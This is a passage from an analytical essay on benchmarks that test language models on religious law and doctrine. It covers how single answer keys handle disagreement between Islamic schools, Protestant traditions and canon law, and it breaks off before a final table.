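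The benchmark draws on existing datasets, including a collection of fatwas on the pilgrimage, a set of questions on Arabic and Islamic culture, and QIAS. If a dataset graded its questions by difficulty, the benchmark uses only the hardest. GPT-4.1 rewrote each item as a short factual question and turned the option marked correct in the original into an answer of one to three sentences. About 26% of the questions concern inheritance and 17% other jurisprudence. The rest cover subjects such as Muhammad's life, creed and the Qur'an.

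The rewriting reduces each item to one answer, but its instructions don't include a check on whether the schools agree. They require GPT-4.1 to state the ruling and its main source and to leave out long explanations. The sample item in the instructions is about ritual washing after eating camel meat. Its gold answer is that washing is required, based on a hadith. That is the Hanbali ruling, and the other three Sunni schools do not require washing. GPT-4.1 therefore worked from an example that gives one school's answer to a disputed question without naming the school.

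Human annotators were unlikely to catch such items, because under Bhatia and colleagues' written guidelines they rate a question's difficulty, the reasoning it needs and its topic, but not whether the gold answer is right. An annotator who notices that a question has several valid scholarly answers should label it as usual and flag the problem in a notes field, if there is one. Bhatia and colleagues describe manual annotation as a safeguard for theological validity and report 83% agreement (a kappa of 0.62) on 315 items that three people each labelled, but they do not report how many flags annotators raised.

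GPT-4.1 also grades the replies, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last label is for replies that leave out the important information but contradict nothing in the gold answer, such as "I don't know". On 200 replies, GPT-4.1 and human graders agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51 reported for agreement between annotators. The three labels are still more informative than a plain accuracy score, as some of the Arabic results show. (The last column is calculated from the other three.)

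| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 69% |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.9% | 22.6% | 61.5% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 47% |

Fanar and ALLaM, both built mainly for Arabic, are only about five points apart on correct answers, but ALLaM gives more than twice as many wrong ones. Someone choosing a model for a mosque's website would want to know that, and a single gold answer makes it cheap to find out. (Abstaining can also be a goal in itself, which is a separate position.)

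Letting models look up Qur'anic verses raised their scores. Averaged over both languages, Fanar-2-27B went from 48.7% to 51.5% when it received the five closest verses with each question, and to 57.3% when it could run its own searches and read verses before answering. The much smaller Qwen3-4B, after extra training, went from 30.8% to 38.9% and then 48.9%. All the models tested are open-weight and fairly small, so these figures are weak evidence of how the leading commercial systems would perform. The searches also covered only the Qur'an, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that this may put models at a disadvantage on questions that depend on hadith or legal literature.

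The paper acknowledges that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools. It therefore concentrates on items with a single answer grounded in a text and leaves disputed cases to future work. This limit is reasonable, but the camel-meat example suggests that it was more a stated aim than a rule applied to every item.

If a disputed question still gets into the benchmark, the grading rules penalise the most careful replies. In one of the grader's examples, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a reply asking which Obama the user means counts as not attempted. A reply asking which school the user follows would presumably get the same label. Another example reply offers three possible pairs of names and counts as incorrect, although one pair is right. A strict grader might also mark a reply incorrect for giving both the Hanbali ruling on camel meat and the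 majority's. The safest reply therefore gives only the ruling in the answer key.

Some questions have no authority that settles the answer. One asks for the main objective of training oneself to love doing good, and its gold answer is true happiness, through inner peace and fulfilment. A model answered that the aim is to form a habit of good deeds, improve one's character, earn rewards and contribute to society. GPT-4.1 marked this answer incorrect. The answer differs from the gold answer, but it is hard to see what authority makes it wrong.

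### Dividing an estate

Inheritance is probably the subject best suited to a single gold answer. The Qur'an sets fractions for many relatives, and jurists have worked out a procedure for the rest. They list the surviving relatives, exclude those whom a closer relative blocks, assign the fixed shares and give any remainder to the residuary heirs, who are mostly relatives through the male line. If the fixed shares add up to more than the estate, jurists reduce them all in proportion, which is called *'awl*.

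*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives an example. A man leaves a wife, a father, a mother and four daughters. The wife is due 1/8, each parent 1/6, and the daughters 2/3 between them:

3/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 + 16/24 = 27/24

The shares exceed the estate by an eighth, so the jurist keeps the numerators and changes the denominator from 24 to 27. If the estate is worth $27,000, the wife gets $3,000, which is a ninth instead of an eighth, and each parent and each daughter gets $4,000. All four Sunni schools accept this result, but even this textbook case has no single answer across Islamic law. Twelver Shi'i jurists reject the adjustment and make the daughters bear the whole shortfall, which would leave the four of them with $14,625 instead of $16,000.

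The example comes from an evaluation of seven models on 1,000 questions from QIAS 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the IslamWeb fatwas into questions with six options each, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed them and reworded ambiguous questions so that each had a single interpretation. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 90.6%, while four of the other models scored below 50%. Because the answer key is fixed, outsiders can test their own systems against the same answers. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) reports a score of 92.7% from a vote among three models, which placed third in the competition.

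The answer key was less useful for detecting fabricated sources. Llama 3 justified one wrong division with a Qur'anic verse that does not exist. Marking only the chosen option would catch the wrong division but not the fake verse, and a model that chose the right option but invented a verse to support it would still get full marks. Islamic studies experts read the models' justifications on 142 questions that all the weaker models had failed, and reported that the open models often fabricated verses or hadiths.

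In *MAWARITH*, Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) deal with part of this problem by scoring the steps as well as the result. They generated 12,500 cases with an online inheritance calculator, which supplied the shares, and two experts added the legal reasoning. A formula then compares each reply with the reference solution. Identifying the heirs, assigning their shares and reaching the final division each count for 30% of the score, and choosing the right adjustment counts for 10%. A program can calculate all of this, so the scoring is fully reproducible, but it is not very exact. A share passes if it is within 0.1 of the reference, on a scale where the whole estate is 1, so a model can give a wife 1/6 instead of 1/8 without losing a mark.

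Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on this measure and the other five models scored between 0.33 and 0.44, even though the prompt listed the relatives. The next competition was based on the same dataset. According to Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues (2026), in *QIAS 2026*, 16 teams took part and the best scored 0.935. The runner-up, at 0.931, used a language model only to read the question and extract the relatives, and a conventional program did the rest. That a program can compute the answers suggests that the field has settled them, though it may only show that the program's author did.

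One of the cases printed in the MAWARITH paper shows how much that qualification matters. The deceased leaves a paternal grandfather, two full brothers, five full sisters and four great-granddaughters through the male line. The great-granddaughters take 2/3. Under the majority rule, the grandfather then gets whichever of three amounts is largest:

- a sixth of the estate (16.7%);
- a third of what remains after the fixed shares (11.1%);
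- the share he would get if he were one more brother dividing the remainder with the siblings (6.1%).

He takes the sixth, and the siblings divide the last sixth, with each brother getting twice as much as each sister. The solution splits the estate into 54 parts to avoid fractions.

Under the Hanafi rule, the siblings get nothing. Abu Hanifa held that a grandfather takes the place of a dead father and excludes brothers and sisters as a father would. The grandfather therefore gets his sixth and the remainder. Umarji gives the same rule to a present-day questioner in *Inheritance Case Involving a Sister With the Grandfather*.

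| Heirs | Majority rule | Hanafi rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four great-granddaughters | 36 | 36 |
| Grandfather | 9 | 18 |
| Two full brothers | 4 | 0 |
| Five full sisters | 5 | 0 |

The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools let the siblings inherit, and so did Abu Hanifa's own students Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani. Imam and Shittu (2025) point out that no Qur'anic text directly names the grandfather as an heir. Jurists therefore had to derive his share from the verse on parents, and they disagreed about how closely he resembles a father.

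A correct Hanafi solution to this problem would score badly on MAWARITH. It names two of the four groups of heirs in the answer key and matches the key only on the great-granddaughters' final share. If the scorer counts the omitted siblings' shares as wrong, the published formula gives the solution at most 0.43. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open-weight models, averaged about the same score over the whole test because it made real mistakes.

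In this case, no court or council has the power to settle the matter between Abu Hanifa and the other schools, and "the majority opinion" is a count of jurists, not an institution that anyone belongs to. A national legislature can settle it for its own courts, but then the heirs need the answer in their country's statute, which may not match the answer key. Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), who built the winning system, note in *CVPD at QIAS 2026* that inheritance rules vary by school and by national civil code, and that the rules programmed into their system do not cover all the major Sunni schools.

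### Standards, exams and codes

Islamic finance does have an institution that issues written decisions. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI) publishes standards on which contracts comply with Islamic law and on what conditions. Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *SAHM*, turned 52 of them into part of a benchmark on Arabic finance. (Another part comes from fatwas and raises different problems.)

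Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the 1,264-page compendium to text, and two experts in Islamic finance checked the result. They examined a quarter of the text closely; 98.7% of that quarter matched the original exactly, and none of the errors in it changed the substance of a ruling. Gemini then drafted questions and answers, which experts revised so that each answer included all of the ruling's conditions and exceptions. The test set has 811 of these questions.

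This is a careful way to build a key, and it shows that a single gold answer need not be very short. The answers average 33 words. A model can easily get the ruling right but omit a condition, so Elbadry and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each reply from 0 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 8.8 and Qwen2.5-72B 5.6. The key still comes from one authority, but scoring with a model makes the approach somewhat more expensive and less reproducible.

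AAOIFI is a recognised authority, and it is qualified to rule on contracts such as cost-plus sales and Islamic bonds, but its decisions may not bind the user. Its standards bind a bank only if a regulator or the bank itself has adopted them. Malaysia's central bank, for example, has its own council of Islamic scholars. An answer key based on AAOIFI's standards suits a compliance officer at a bank that follows them, but is less suitable for a customer whose own mufti considers one of the approved contracts to be disguised interest.

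An exam answer key seems safer still, because the examiner decides what earns a mark. Israel's Chief Rabbinate sets exams for rabbinical ordination (*semicha*). *LLM Semicha, Part I*, a Substack post, describes an informal test of three models on part of one exam question with a published answer. The question concerns forbidden food that will become permitted later. The standard example is an egg laid on a festival. A small amount of forbidden food usually loses its separate status when mixed into a larger amount of permitted food, and the candidate has to explain why this kind does not.

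Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3 out of 10, while OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0. The marker's comments are more useful than the scores. R1 relied on a nonexistent passage from the Tosafot, a set of medieval commentaries on the Talmud, and both R1 and o3-mini gave the wrong section of the *Shulchan Arukh*. The test exposed the invented passage, but it took a marker who knew the texts to spot it. R1 scored 0 even though the marker thought its general explanation was broadly in the right direction. The scores don't show what current systems can do, because one marker graded one part of one question and newer models have long since replaced those tested.

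The more lasting difficulty is who has the authority to answer. The Rabbinate's examiners have authority over who passes, and the key records what a candidate should write. Someone who has just found the egg in a bowl of other eggs wants to know whether to eat them, and would normally ask their own rabbi. The exam answer also includes more than one explanation. Claude lost marks for leaving out the reason given by Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, and for misstating the one given by the Ran, a fourteenth-century authority. An official key can therefore require a candidate to know how authorities differ, which a one-line gold answer cannot do.

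The Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law meets the conditions best. Catholics do not dispute the pope's power to legislate, and the Code specifies whom it binds. No benchmark appears to use it as an answer key, although FaithfulBench draws on it to supplement the Catechism, so the test here has to be hypothetical.

First cousins can marry in the Catholic Church only with a dispensation, which relaxes a law of the Church in a particular case for a good reason and which a bishop can grant. Without one, the Code makes the marriage invalid, so a benchmark writer might naturally record "no" as the gold answer. A model that replied "only with a dispensation" would then contradict the key while giving the better answer. For a brother and sister, "no" is complete because the Code permits no dispensation. Doubt can also make a simple "no" incomplete. A doubtful law does not bind, and if the doubt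 is about the facts, such as whether a couple really are cousins, the bishop can generally dispense.

These gaps are easier to repair than the ones in inheritance law because the legislator created them and wrote down how they work. The question of whether first cousins in the Latin Church can validly marry without a dispensation, for example, has one right answer. A question about the grandfather's case will have one only if it names a school or a country.

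### Declaring the school

A single answer key marks another school's correct answer wrong, and a few such errors can change a ranking. The two best systems in QIAS 2026 were 0.004 apart, or two whole cases out of the 500 in the test. A system that followed Hanafi rules would lose at least 0.57 of a case on an estate like the one above, so four such estates could drop it from first place. Neither the MAWARITH paper nor the competition report counts the cases that pair a grandfather with siblings.

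The usual reply is that a dataset can declare its school. *MirathQA* (iWAN RG, 2026), the announcement of the dataset of that name, describes 1,394 questions built from 242 real cases in Hanbali sources and calls the dataset a test of Hanbali inheritance reasoning. MAWARITH goes further and puts the declaration in the prompt, which tells the model to solve the case as a specialist in the majority's doctrine. A model that then gives the Hanafi division has not followed its instructions, so it is fair to mark its answer wrong.

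This reply rebuts the charge of unfairness, but it means that a score of 0.935 measures only agreement with the majority opinion. The score is still useful to a Shafi'i family, but a Hanafi family with a surviving grandfather learns very little from it. Bouchekif and colleagues accept this and list the restriction to the majority opinion as their first limitation.

Declarations of school also tend to disappear when researchers reuse the data. The template that Bhatia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 has fields for the category, the question and the gold answer, but none for the school. If they had used MirathQA as a source, its Hanbali rulings could have entered IslamicFaithQA with nothing to identify them as Hanbali.

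## Scoring only the questions on which authorities agree

A benchmark builder can also keep the single answer key and remove the disputed questions, so that no answer is marked wrong for following one tradition rather than another. Of the examples so far, this would keep the question about when the dawn prayer begins and remove those about the absent funeral prayer, washing after eating camel meat and the grandfather's inheritance. The question about the estate shared by a wife, two parents and four daughters would stay in a test of Sunni law, but not in one that also covers Twelver Shi'i law.

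This approach only requires the builder to know whether the authorities give the same answer, so no one needs the power to settle disputes. Determining whether they agree is harder than it sounds, and builders have used different methods.

The easiest way is to define the common ground in advance. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 807 questions about subjects such as health, money, relationships and faith. They marked the answers against commitments they believe the major Christian traditions share, based on Scripture, the historic creeds and moral teaching. They left out doctrines on which Christians have no wide consensus, such as the sacraments and church government.

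Scoring can be controversial even when people share a doctrine. In one of their examples, a user who has been badly hurt by a friend is struggling to forgive. One reply, which scores low, recommends forgiveness as a way to heal and suggests a therapist. Another, which scores high, recommends forgiveness because Scripture commands it and suggests prayer and a pastor. The user never mentioned being a Christian. People who agree that Christians must forgive could still disagree about whether advice to a stranger has to cite the Bible.

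### Seven Protestant traditions

Kadous and colleagues measured agreement rather than assuming it, though only after a first attempt failed. Protestants share a 66-book Bible but have no common standard for interpreting it. Lutherans have the Book of Concord, Presbyterians the Westminster Standards and many Baptists the Baptist Faith and Message, but each binds only the churches that adopt it.

The team first wrote 100 scenarios covering six denominational families, with a single guide to good Protestant counsel. On FaithfulBench's scale from −1 to +1, the mean score with that guide in the prompt was +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on Methodist ones. The team concluded that the scores reflected which denomination the guide resembled, and withdrew the scenarios from scoring.

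The gap of 0.47 within Protestantism is large. It is about twice the gap between religions in the current benchmark, where the best and worst averages with a guide among the eight traditions are 0.23 apart. However, the Methodist scenarios may have been harder. Running the same scenarios again with a Methodist guide would have helped to separate the two explanations.

For the second attempt, the team wrote 50 questions of the kind people bring to a pastor and registered the study plan in advance. A language model answered each question seven times, once each for the Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist traditions. Each time it used only texts that the tradition treats as authoritative. For example, the Anglican answers relied on the Thirty-Nine Articles, and the Methodist ones on the Articles of Religion and John Wesley's sermons.

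Two models then compared the seven answers to each question and judged whether the advice was the same, and a third settled their disagreements. These coders worked blind. In a comparison like this, that normally means that they don't know which tradition produced which answer, so a coder that expects Anglicans and Anabaptists to differ can't read a difference into two similar replies. (The wording of an answer may still give its tradition away.) The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of questions:

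| Result of the comparison | Questions | Kept for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Same concrete advice from all seven | 39 (78%) | 36 |
| Different emphasis | 3 (6%) | 0 |
| Different substance | 8 (16%) | 0 |

The team dropped one of the 39 questions because none of the traditions addressed it. They dropped two more because mainline and evangelical Protestants would disagree on them, and a single answer would misrepresent one side. All seven sets of texts had supported the same advice on those two questions, but several of the texts are centuries old, so their agreement is weak evidence that churches agree today.

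The substantive disagreements were mainly about the use of force, oaths, rules about the body and the calendar, and rules about money and the household. Protestants have disagreed about force and oaths since the sixteenth century. The Schleitheim Confession, which Anabaptists adopted in 1527, forbids Christians to swear oaths or use the sword, while the Thirty-Nine Articles allow them to swear before a magistrate and serve in wars. Because the Protestant score leaves out questions about oaths, a Mennonite who has to give evidence in court can't use it to judge how well a model answers them.

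The subjects that dropped out are also the closest to religious law, since they concern whether, when and on what terms an act is allowed. The same filter could remove much more than a fifth of a benchmark of only legal questions.

Even for pastoral questions, 78% may be too high. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that one model family both wrote and coded all seven sets of answers. Shared habits would tend to make the answers look alike. The same paper finds that when a user's faith isn't stated, models default to the language of secular counselling, whichever tradition the dilemma comes from. A model with this tendency could easily write similar answers for seven different confessions, and a related model could fail to detect any remaining differences. Pastors from each tradition could test this by answering a sample of the questions themselves.

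The sample is also small. Even if the 50 questions were a random selection of what Protestants ask, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

The set of agreed questions also depends on which traditions are compared, since adding a tradition can shrink that set but never enlarge it. Without the Anabaptists, some of the questions about oaths and force would probably have counted as agreed. The study also treats each tradition as having a single position. The team noted disagreements within traditions, such as those between the conservative Missouri Synod and the more liberal Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, but did not resolve them.

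To check that the 36 questions represent Protestantism more widely, the team compared them with two evangelical documents, the Lausanne Covenant and the National Association of Evangelicals' Statement of Faith. Their expert reviewer pointed out that mainline Protestants would not accept these as representative. The check is therefore weak evidence that the questions represent mainline Protestants.

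### Consensus in Islamic law

In Islamic law, scholarly consensus (*ijma*) has legal force. It is usually defined as the agreement of all qualified jurists of a period after Muhammad's death on a particular ruling. Its defenders cite a hadith in which Muhammad says that his community will not agree on an error. In classical theory, later jurists may not reopen a question that consensus has settled. A benchmark builder might hope to use these settled questions as a ready-made list of safe ones to ask.

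Jurists disagree about which rulings are settled by consensus. Everyone accepts basic duties such as the five daily prayers and the Ramadan fast, but consensus on other matters is harder to establish. Ibn Hazm, the Zahiri jurist, recognised only the consensus of the Companions, the Muslims who had known Muhammad in person. Most jurists also accept the consensus of later generations, though they disagree about which jurists count towards it.

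Jurists also disagree about whether silence counts as agreement. If some jurists announce a ruling and nobody objects, many Hanafis treat this as consensus. Al-Shafi'i, by most accounts, did not, since a jurist may keep quiet without agreeing. The Protestant study had a smaller version of this problem, because the question on which all seven traditions were silent initially counted as agreement.

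Jurists also lived as far apart as Spain and Central Asia, so no one could have polled them all. According to a well-known report, Ahmad ibn Hanbal, namesake of the Hanbali school, called anyone who claimed consensus a liar, because people might have disagreed without the claimant knowing.

In divorce law, the four Sunni schools can agree on a rule that other authorities reject. If a husband pronounces divorce three times in one sitting, the established doctrine of all four schools counts this as three divorces, so he cannot take his wife back or remarry her unless she has since married another man and that marriage has ended. Many jurists have claimed consensus for this rule. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, denied that a consensus existed and counted the three pronouncements as a single divorce, which the husband can normally revoke during the wife's waiting period. Egypt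 adopted the single count by law in 1929. A benchmark builder who checked the four schools would find agreement, keep the question, and mark answers that follow Egyptian law as wrong.

The *IslamTrust* benchmark relies on this kind of consensus. It is meant to test whether models follow ethical principles on which the Sunni schools agree, and its authors say they built it on guidelines that ensure objectivity. Most of them work at ELTE, a university in Budapest. ELTE's announcement, *IslamTrust Project Presented at MusIML Workshop Co-located With NeurIPS 2025* (2025), describes 406 multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English, in six categories that include misconceptions, ethics and everyday decisions.

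Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues (2025) write in *Dataset Card for IslamTrust* that they collected the material by hand, mainly from IslamQA.info, IslamQA.org and other Islamic websites. Judging by this description, they did not poll the schools one by one, the way Kadous and colleagues did with the Protestant texts. The card has a field for the source of each correct answer but none for the schools that hold it. A fatwa that claims consensus is still one scholar's report about all the others, and such reports can be contested, as the dispute over triple divorce shows.

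The best Arabic-focused model in the original evaluation scored 66.5% overall, with 71.4% in Arabic and 61.6% in English. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a paper about a system for answering questions on Islam, lists seven later scores on the same benchmark, five of them between 94.2% and 95.6%. The highest and lowest of those five differ by only about six questions, so the benchmark now does little to distinguish good systems. This may be a common problem with multiple-choice questions on points of consensus, because introductions to Islam tend to cover what all Sunni scholars accept, and models are trained on many such introductions.

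Questions on which authorities agree can still be difficult if they test advice instead of recognition. On the 36 Protestant scenarios, the five models in FaithfulBench averaged +0.05 when they had no information about the user's religion. The average rose to +0.58 when one line of the prompt identified the user as a practising Protestant, and to +0.82 with the one-page guide.

### What the filter removes

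The most serious objection is that people need help with the questions this method leaves out. Few Muslims need to ask a chatbot whether to fast in Ramadan. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) gives the example of someone whose Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as an infant was real. The user wants to know how to explain this to both of them. A consensus filter would remove the question because the two churches disagree, which is why the user is asking.

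Chao's own benchmark keeps disputed questions. They make up half of its 120 scenarios, with 35 on matters that divide churches, such as baptism and ordination, and 25 on less certain matters, such as the details of the end times. Replies to these earn marks for representing the traditions accurately and for not overstating how certain an answer is.

Neither this half nor the 22% in the Protestant study estimates how often real users ask about disputed matters, because researchers wrote both sets of questions. A sample of real conversations would be better evidence.

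If every question in a test has one agreed answer, a model that presents everything as settled will also do as well as one that distinguishes settled questions from disputed ones. Chao's judges checked for errors in both directions in 2,198 replies from models without special instructions. They found 54 that treated a core Christian doctrine as optional and 40 that overstated the standing of one denomination's view. A benchmark limited to agreed questions can catch the first error but will usually miss the second.

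This could mislead developers. When Chao added an instruction to compare different perspectives, the average score fell by 3.3 points out of 100 on core doctrine but by only 0.9 on matters that divide churches. A developer who tested only questions on which churches agree would see a strong reason to discourage comparison and would not learn that the drop is much smaller on disputed questions.

Kadous and colleagues describe the Protestant score as an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant. This is true only if models do worse on the disputed questions. Take a Methodist whose questions are agreed or disputed in the same proportions as in the study. With the guide in the prompt, the average over all of them would be:

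0.78 × 0.82 + 0.22 × d

Here d is the average score on the disputed questions. If d were −1, the overall result would be +0.42, and if d were +1, it would be +0.86, slightly above the supposed upper bound. The low Methodist score in the first attempt is some reason to expect d to be below +0.82.

In Chao's results, models without special instructions averaged 84.5 on core doctrine, 88.7 on matters that divide churches and 90.1 on the less certain matters, so disputed questions aren't always harder for models. These scores don't refute the upper bound, because a model can score well on a disputed question in that benchmark by describing each side fairly, which is a different task from telling a Methodist what Methodism requires. How much a consensus score overstates a model's ability depends on what counts as a good answer to the questions left out.

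### A partial measure

A defender can accept most of these objections and reply that a valid measure of part of a subject is better than an invalid measure of all of it. The Protestant case supports this reply. Nobody could say what a score on the original 100 scenarios meant. The 36 that replaced them cover less ground, but a low score on them gives any of the seven traditions reason for concern, because each tradition's own texts support the expected advice.

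The 36 questions that remain after this reduction are too few to rank similar models. When the prompt identified the user as a Protestant, four of the five models scored between +0.54 and +0.73, each with a margin of error of 0.12 to 0.15. Their order could easily change with another 36 questions.

The reply also holds only if readers remember that the builder removed the questions on which authorities disagree. FaithfulBench ranks Protestantism fifth of eight traditions, but the team filtered the Protestant questions for agreement among seven separate traditions and did not filter the Sunni or Catholic questions this way. The ranking therefore compares the least contested Protestant questions with a broader selection from other traditions. Publishing the number of excluded questions beside the score would make this difference harder to overlook.

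For the questions on which Protestants disagree, Kadous and colleagues write that they have no method yet.

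## Naming the school in the question

Kadous and colleagues dropped questions about oaths because Protestants disagree about them. A benchmark builder can keep disputed questions like these, and still write a single gold answer for each, by naming the tradition in the question. "Does the Schleitheim Confession allow Anabaptists to swear oaths?" has one answer, which anyone can check in the confession. Likewise, the *Shulchan Arukh* gives two answers on eating rice at Passover, but only one is the Ashkenazi custom, so a question about Ashkenazi custom has one answer.

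Naming the school also changes the model's task. When "What is the ruling on the funeral prayer for an absent person?" becomes "What is the Maliki ruling?", the model has to report a school's position rather than give a verdict on the act. A Hanbali scholar who thinks the Maliki jurists are mistaken can still grade the answer, because the scholar only has to know what they hold.

Naming the school will not change the answer to every question. Elbadry and colleagues found significant disagreement between schools on 289 items, or 14.4%, of their Islamic finance data. The share was 22% for *zakat*, the obligatory alms, which jurists calculate in different ways, and only 8% for interest. It may well be different for prayer or marriage. On the disputed items, they accept any legitimate ruling, which is an alternative to naming the school in the question.

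### FiqhQA

Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA to test whether models can answer according to a particular school. They worked from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a 45-volume reference work that sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools by topic. They consulted an expert on what to include, then manually extracted each school's rulings on prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving, and pilgrimage.

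GPT-4o then turned each ruling into a question and an answer in Arabic. Native speakers checked the results, and the team rewrote questions so broad that several answers would fit. GPT-4o also translated the pairs into English, and human annotators corrected the translations.

The dataset has 960 pairs, from 120 questions with four schools' answers in two languages, but they are less varied than that number suggests. In the funeral-prayer item, the Hanafi and Maliki answers are identical except for the jurist's name, and the Shafi'i and Hanbali answers are nearly identical. The item's eight pairs therefore contain only two rulings, and a model that ignored the school's name and always gave the Hanafi ruling would get half of them right.

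An average over all 960 pairs can't show how well a model knows which school holds which position. The sample record marks the funeral question as one on which the schools disagree, but the published results don't separate such questions from the rest. Counting a question as correct only if the model gets all four schools right would be a stricter test and need no new data.

Atif and colleagues published their results in October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the six they tested, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the method. The table gives the percentage of replies from the three best models that GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated fully correct.

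| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 | 26 |

The other three models averaged between 15% and 24% in English and between 6% and 9% in Arabic.

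With 120 questions per school, each score has a margin of error of about nine points. The 19-point gap between GPT-4o's Hanafi and Maliki scores in English is too large to plausibly be chance, but the gap between Maliki and Shafi'i could be. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned from more Hanafi material because more of it is online. They also say that Gemini and Fanar show no such disparity. This is true of Fanar, but Gemini's English scores range from 34% to 50%.

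The answer key could also be responsible. The team knows the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed omissions or inconsistencies. If similar mistakes remained in the Maliki entries, models would lose marks for correct answers.

The drop from English to Arabic is odd, since the source is in Arabic. GPT-4o's fully correct replies fell from 46% to 28%, but its fully wrong ones rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the difference was in replies rated "partially correct". Fanar was fully wrong slightly less often in Arabic than in English. So the lower Arabic scores of these two models, which tied for first place in Arabic, mostly reflect more replies that the judge rated incomplete or partly inaccurate, rather than more that it rated wrong.

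Some of these replies may have been incomplete because the models followed instructions. In the prompts they published for a related test of when models decline to answer, Atif and colleagues told the model to leave out proofs from the Qur'an and hadith. The reference answers on the funeral prayer include such proofs, so if the main prompt had the same instruction, a model that obeyed it could have lost a mark.

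### One model as author and judge

GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, translated them and graded the replies, and it also scored highest in English. Abdelaal and colleagues object that a single model wrote the answers, but the benchmark's team took the rulings from the encyclopedia and GPT-4o supplied the wording. The objection would be very strong if GPT-4o had supplied the rulings from memory, but then it should also have scored far above 46%.

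The wording can still matter. The judge gives the top rating only to replies that mean the same as the reference answer, and GPT-4o's replies are more likely to resemble reference answers that GPT-4o also wrote. This would tend to get partly correct replies rated as fully correct. GPT-4o's lead over Gemini in English fits that pattern, since it had more fully correct replies (46% to 41%) but about the same share of fully wrong ones (17% to 16%). A small preference for GPT-4o's phrasing could account for its first place.

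GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with the human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it may still have been somewhat lenient towards its own replies. The paper reports human–judge agreement for each language but not for each model tested, so the average could hide this leniency. The human check also covered only 12 questions per school in each language, too few to show whether the judge was stricter on one school than on another.

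Atif and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Haiku as a judge but rejected it because it agreed less with the annotators, though the difference was small in English. Ranking the models by Haiku's marks too would have been an easy way to check whether GPT-4o favored its own answers.

### Wrong options from other schools

IslamicMMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't need a judge. Of its 4,000 jurisprudence questions, 820 name a school and ask which of four rulings it holds. The wrong options are other schools' rulings or plausible variations on the right one. One question asks for the Maliki position on learning sorcery, and the options range from a major sin to apostasy. A model that can recall all the rulings on a topic but can't match them to schools can only guess.

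Researchers can use this format to detect madhab confusion, where a model returns the wrong school's ruling. Abdelaal and colleagues identified the error by reading wrong answers and do not report how often it occurs. If the builders recorded which school each wrong option came from, a program could count these errors and show, for instance, whether a model that misses Maliki rulings usually gives Hanafi ones instead.

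The paper does not report accuracy on the 820 questions alone. It gives each model's accuracy on questions tagged with a particular school, which may include other types of question that name one. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
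| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 79.2 |

The printed percentages are consistent with roughly 180 to 200 questions per school. A difference of up to about eight points between two schools could therefore be chance, and none of these four models is clearly more accurate on one school than on another.

GPT-4o's Hanafi lead in FiqhQA does not appear in IslamicMMLU, which is entirely in Arabic. In the Arabic half of FiqhQA, GPT-4o's Hanafi score was only four points above its Maliki score. A faulty answer key should have lowered the Maliki scores in both languages, since the English answers are translations of the Arabic ones. The lead therefore seems more likely to come from GPT-4o's English training data, but Gemini's Maliki score was low in both languages, so errors in the key may also have contributed.

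For some questions, the school's name is too broad. *IslamicTurathBench* has a question about whether a Companion's word or deed is binding in matters of worship where analogy has no role. The question is limited to what leading Shafi'i scholars inferred from al-Shafi'i's later doctrine, because he changed his mind on several points and his followers had to work out what the change implied. Elmahjub and colleagues' prompts can be even more specific, naming a book and even the page. This makes the answer more definite, but the question less like one a member of the public would ask.

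### When users don't state their faith

In all these benchmarks the model is told which school to apply, but a person asking a chatbot may not mention one. No one appears to have asked the same legal questions with and without the school's name and scored both sets of replies for the same person. The closest evidence comes from FaithfulBench, in which Kadous and colleagues varied the information they gave the model about the user's religion.

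The model received no information about the user's faith (unstated), one line saying the user practised the faith and wanted to live by it (stated), or the tradition's one-page guide (guided). The scores below are averages over five models after the user pushed back.

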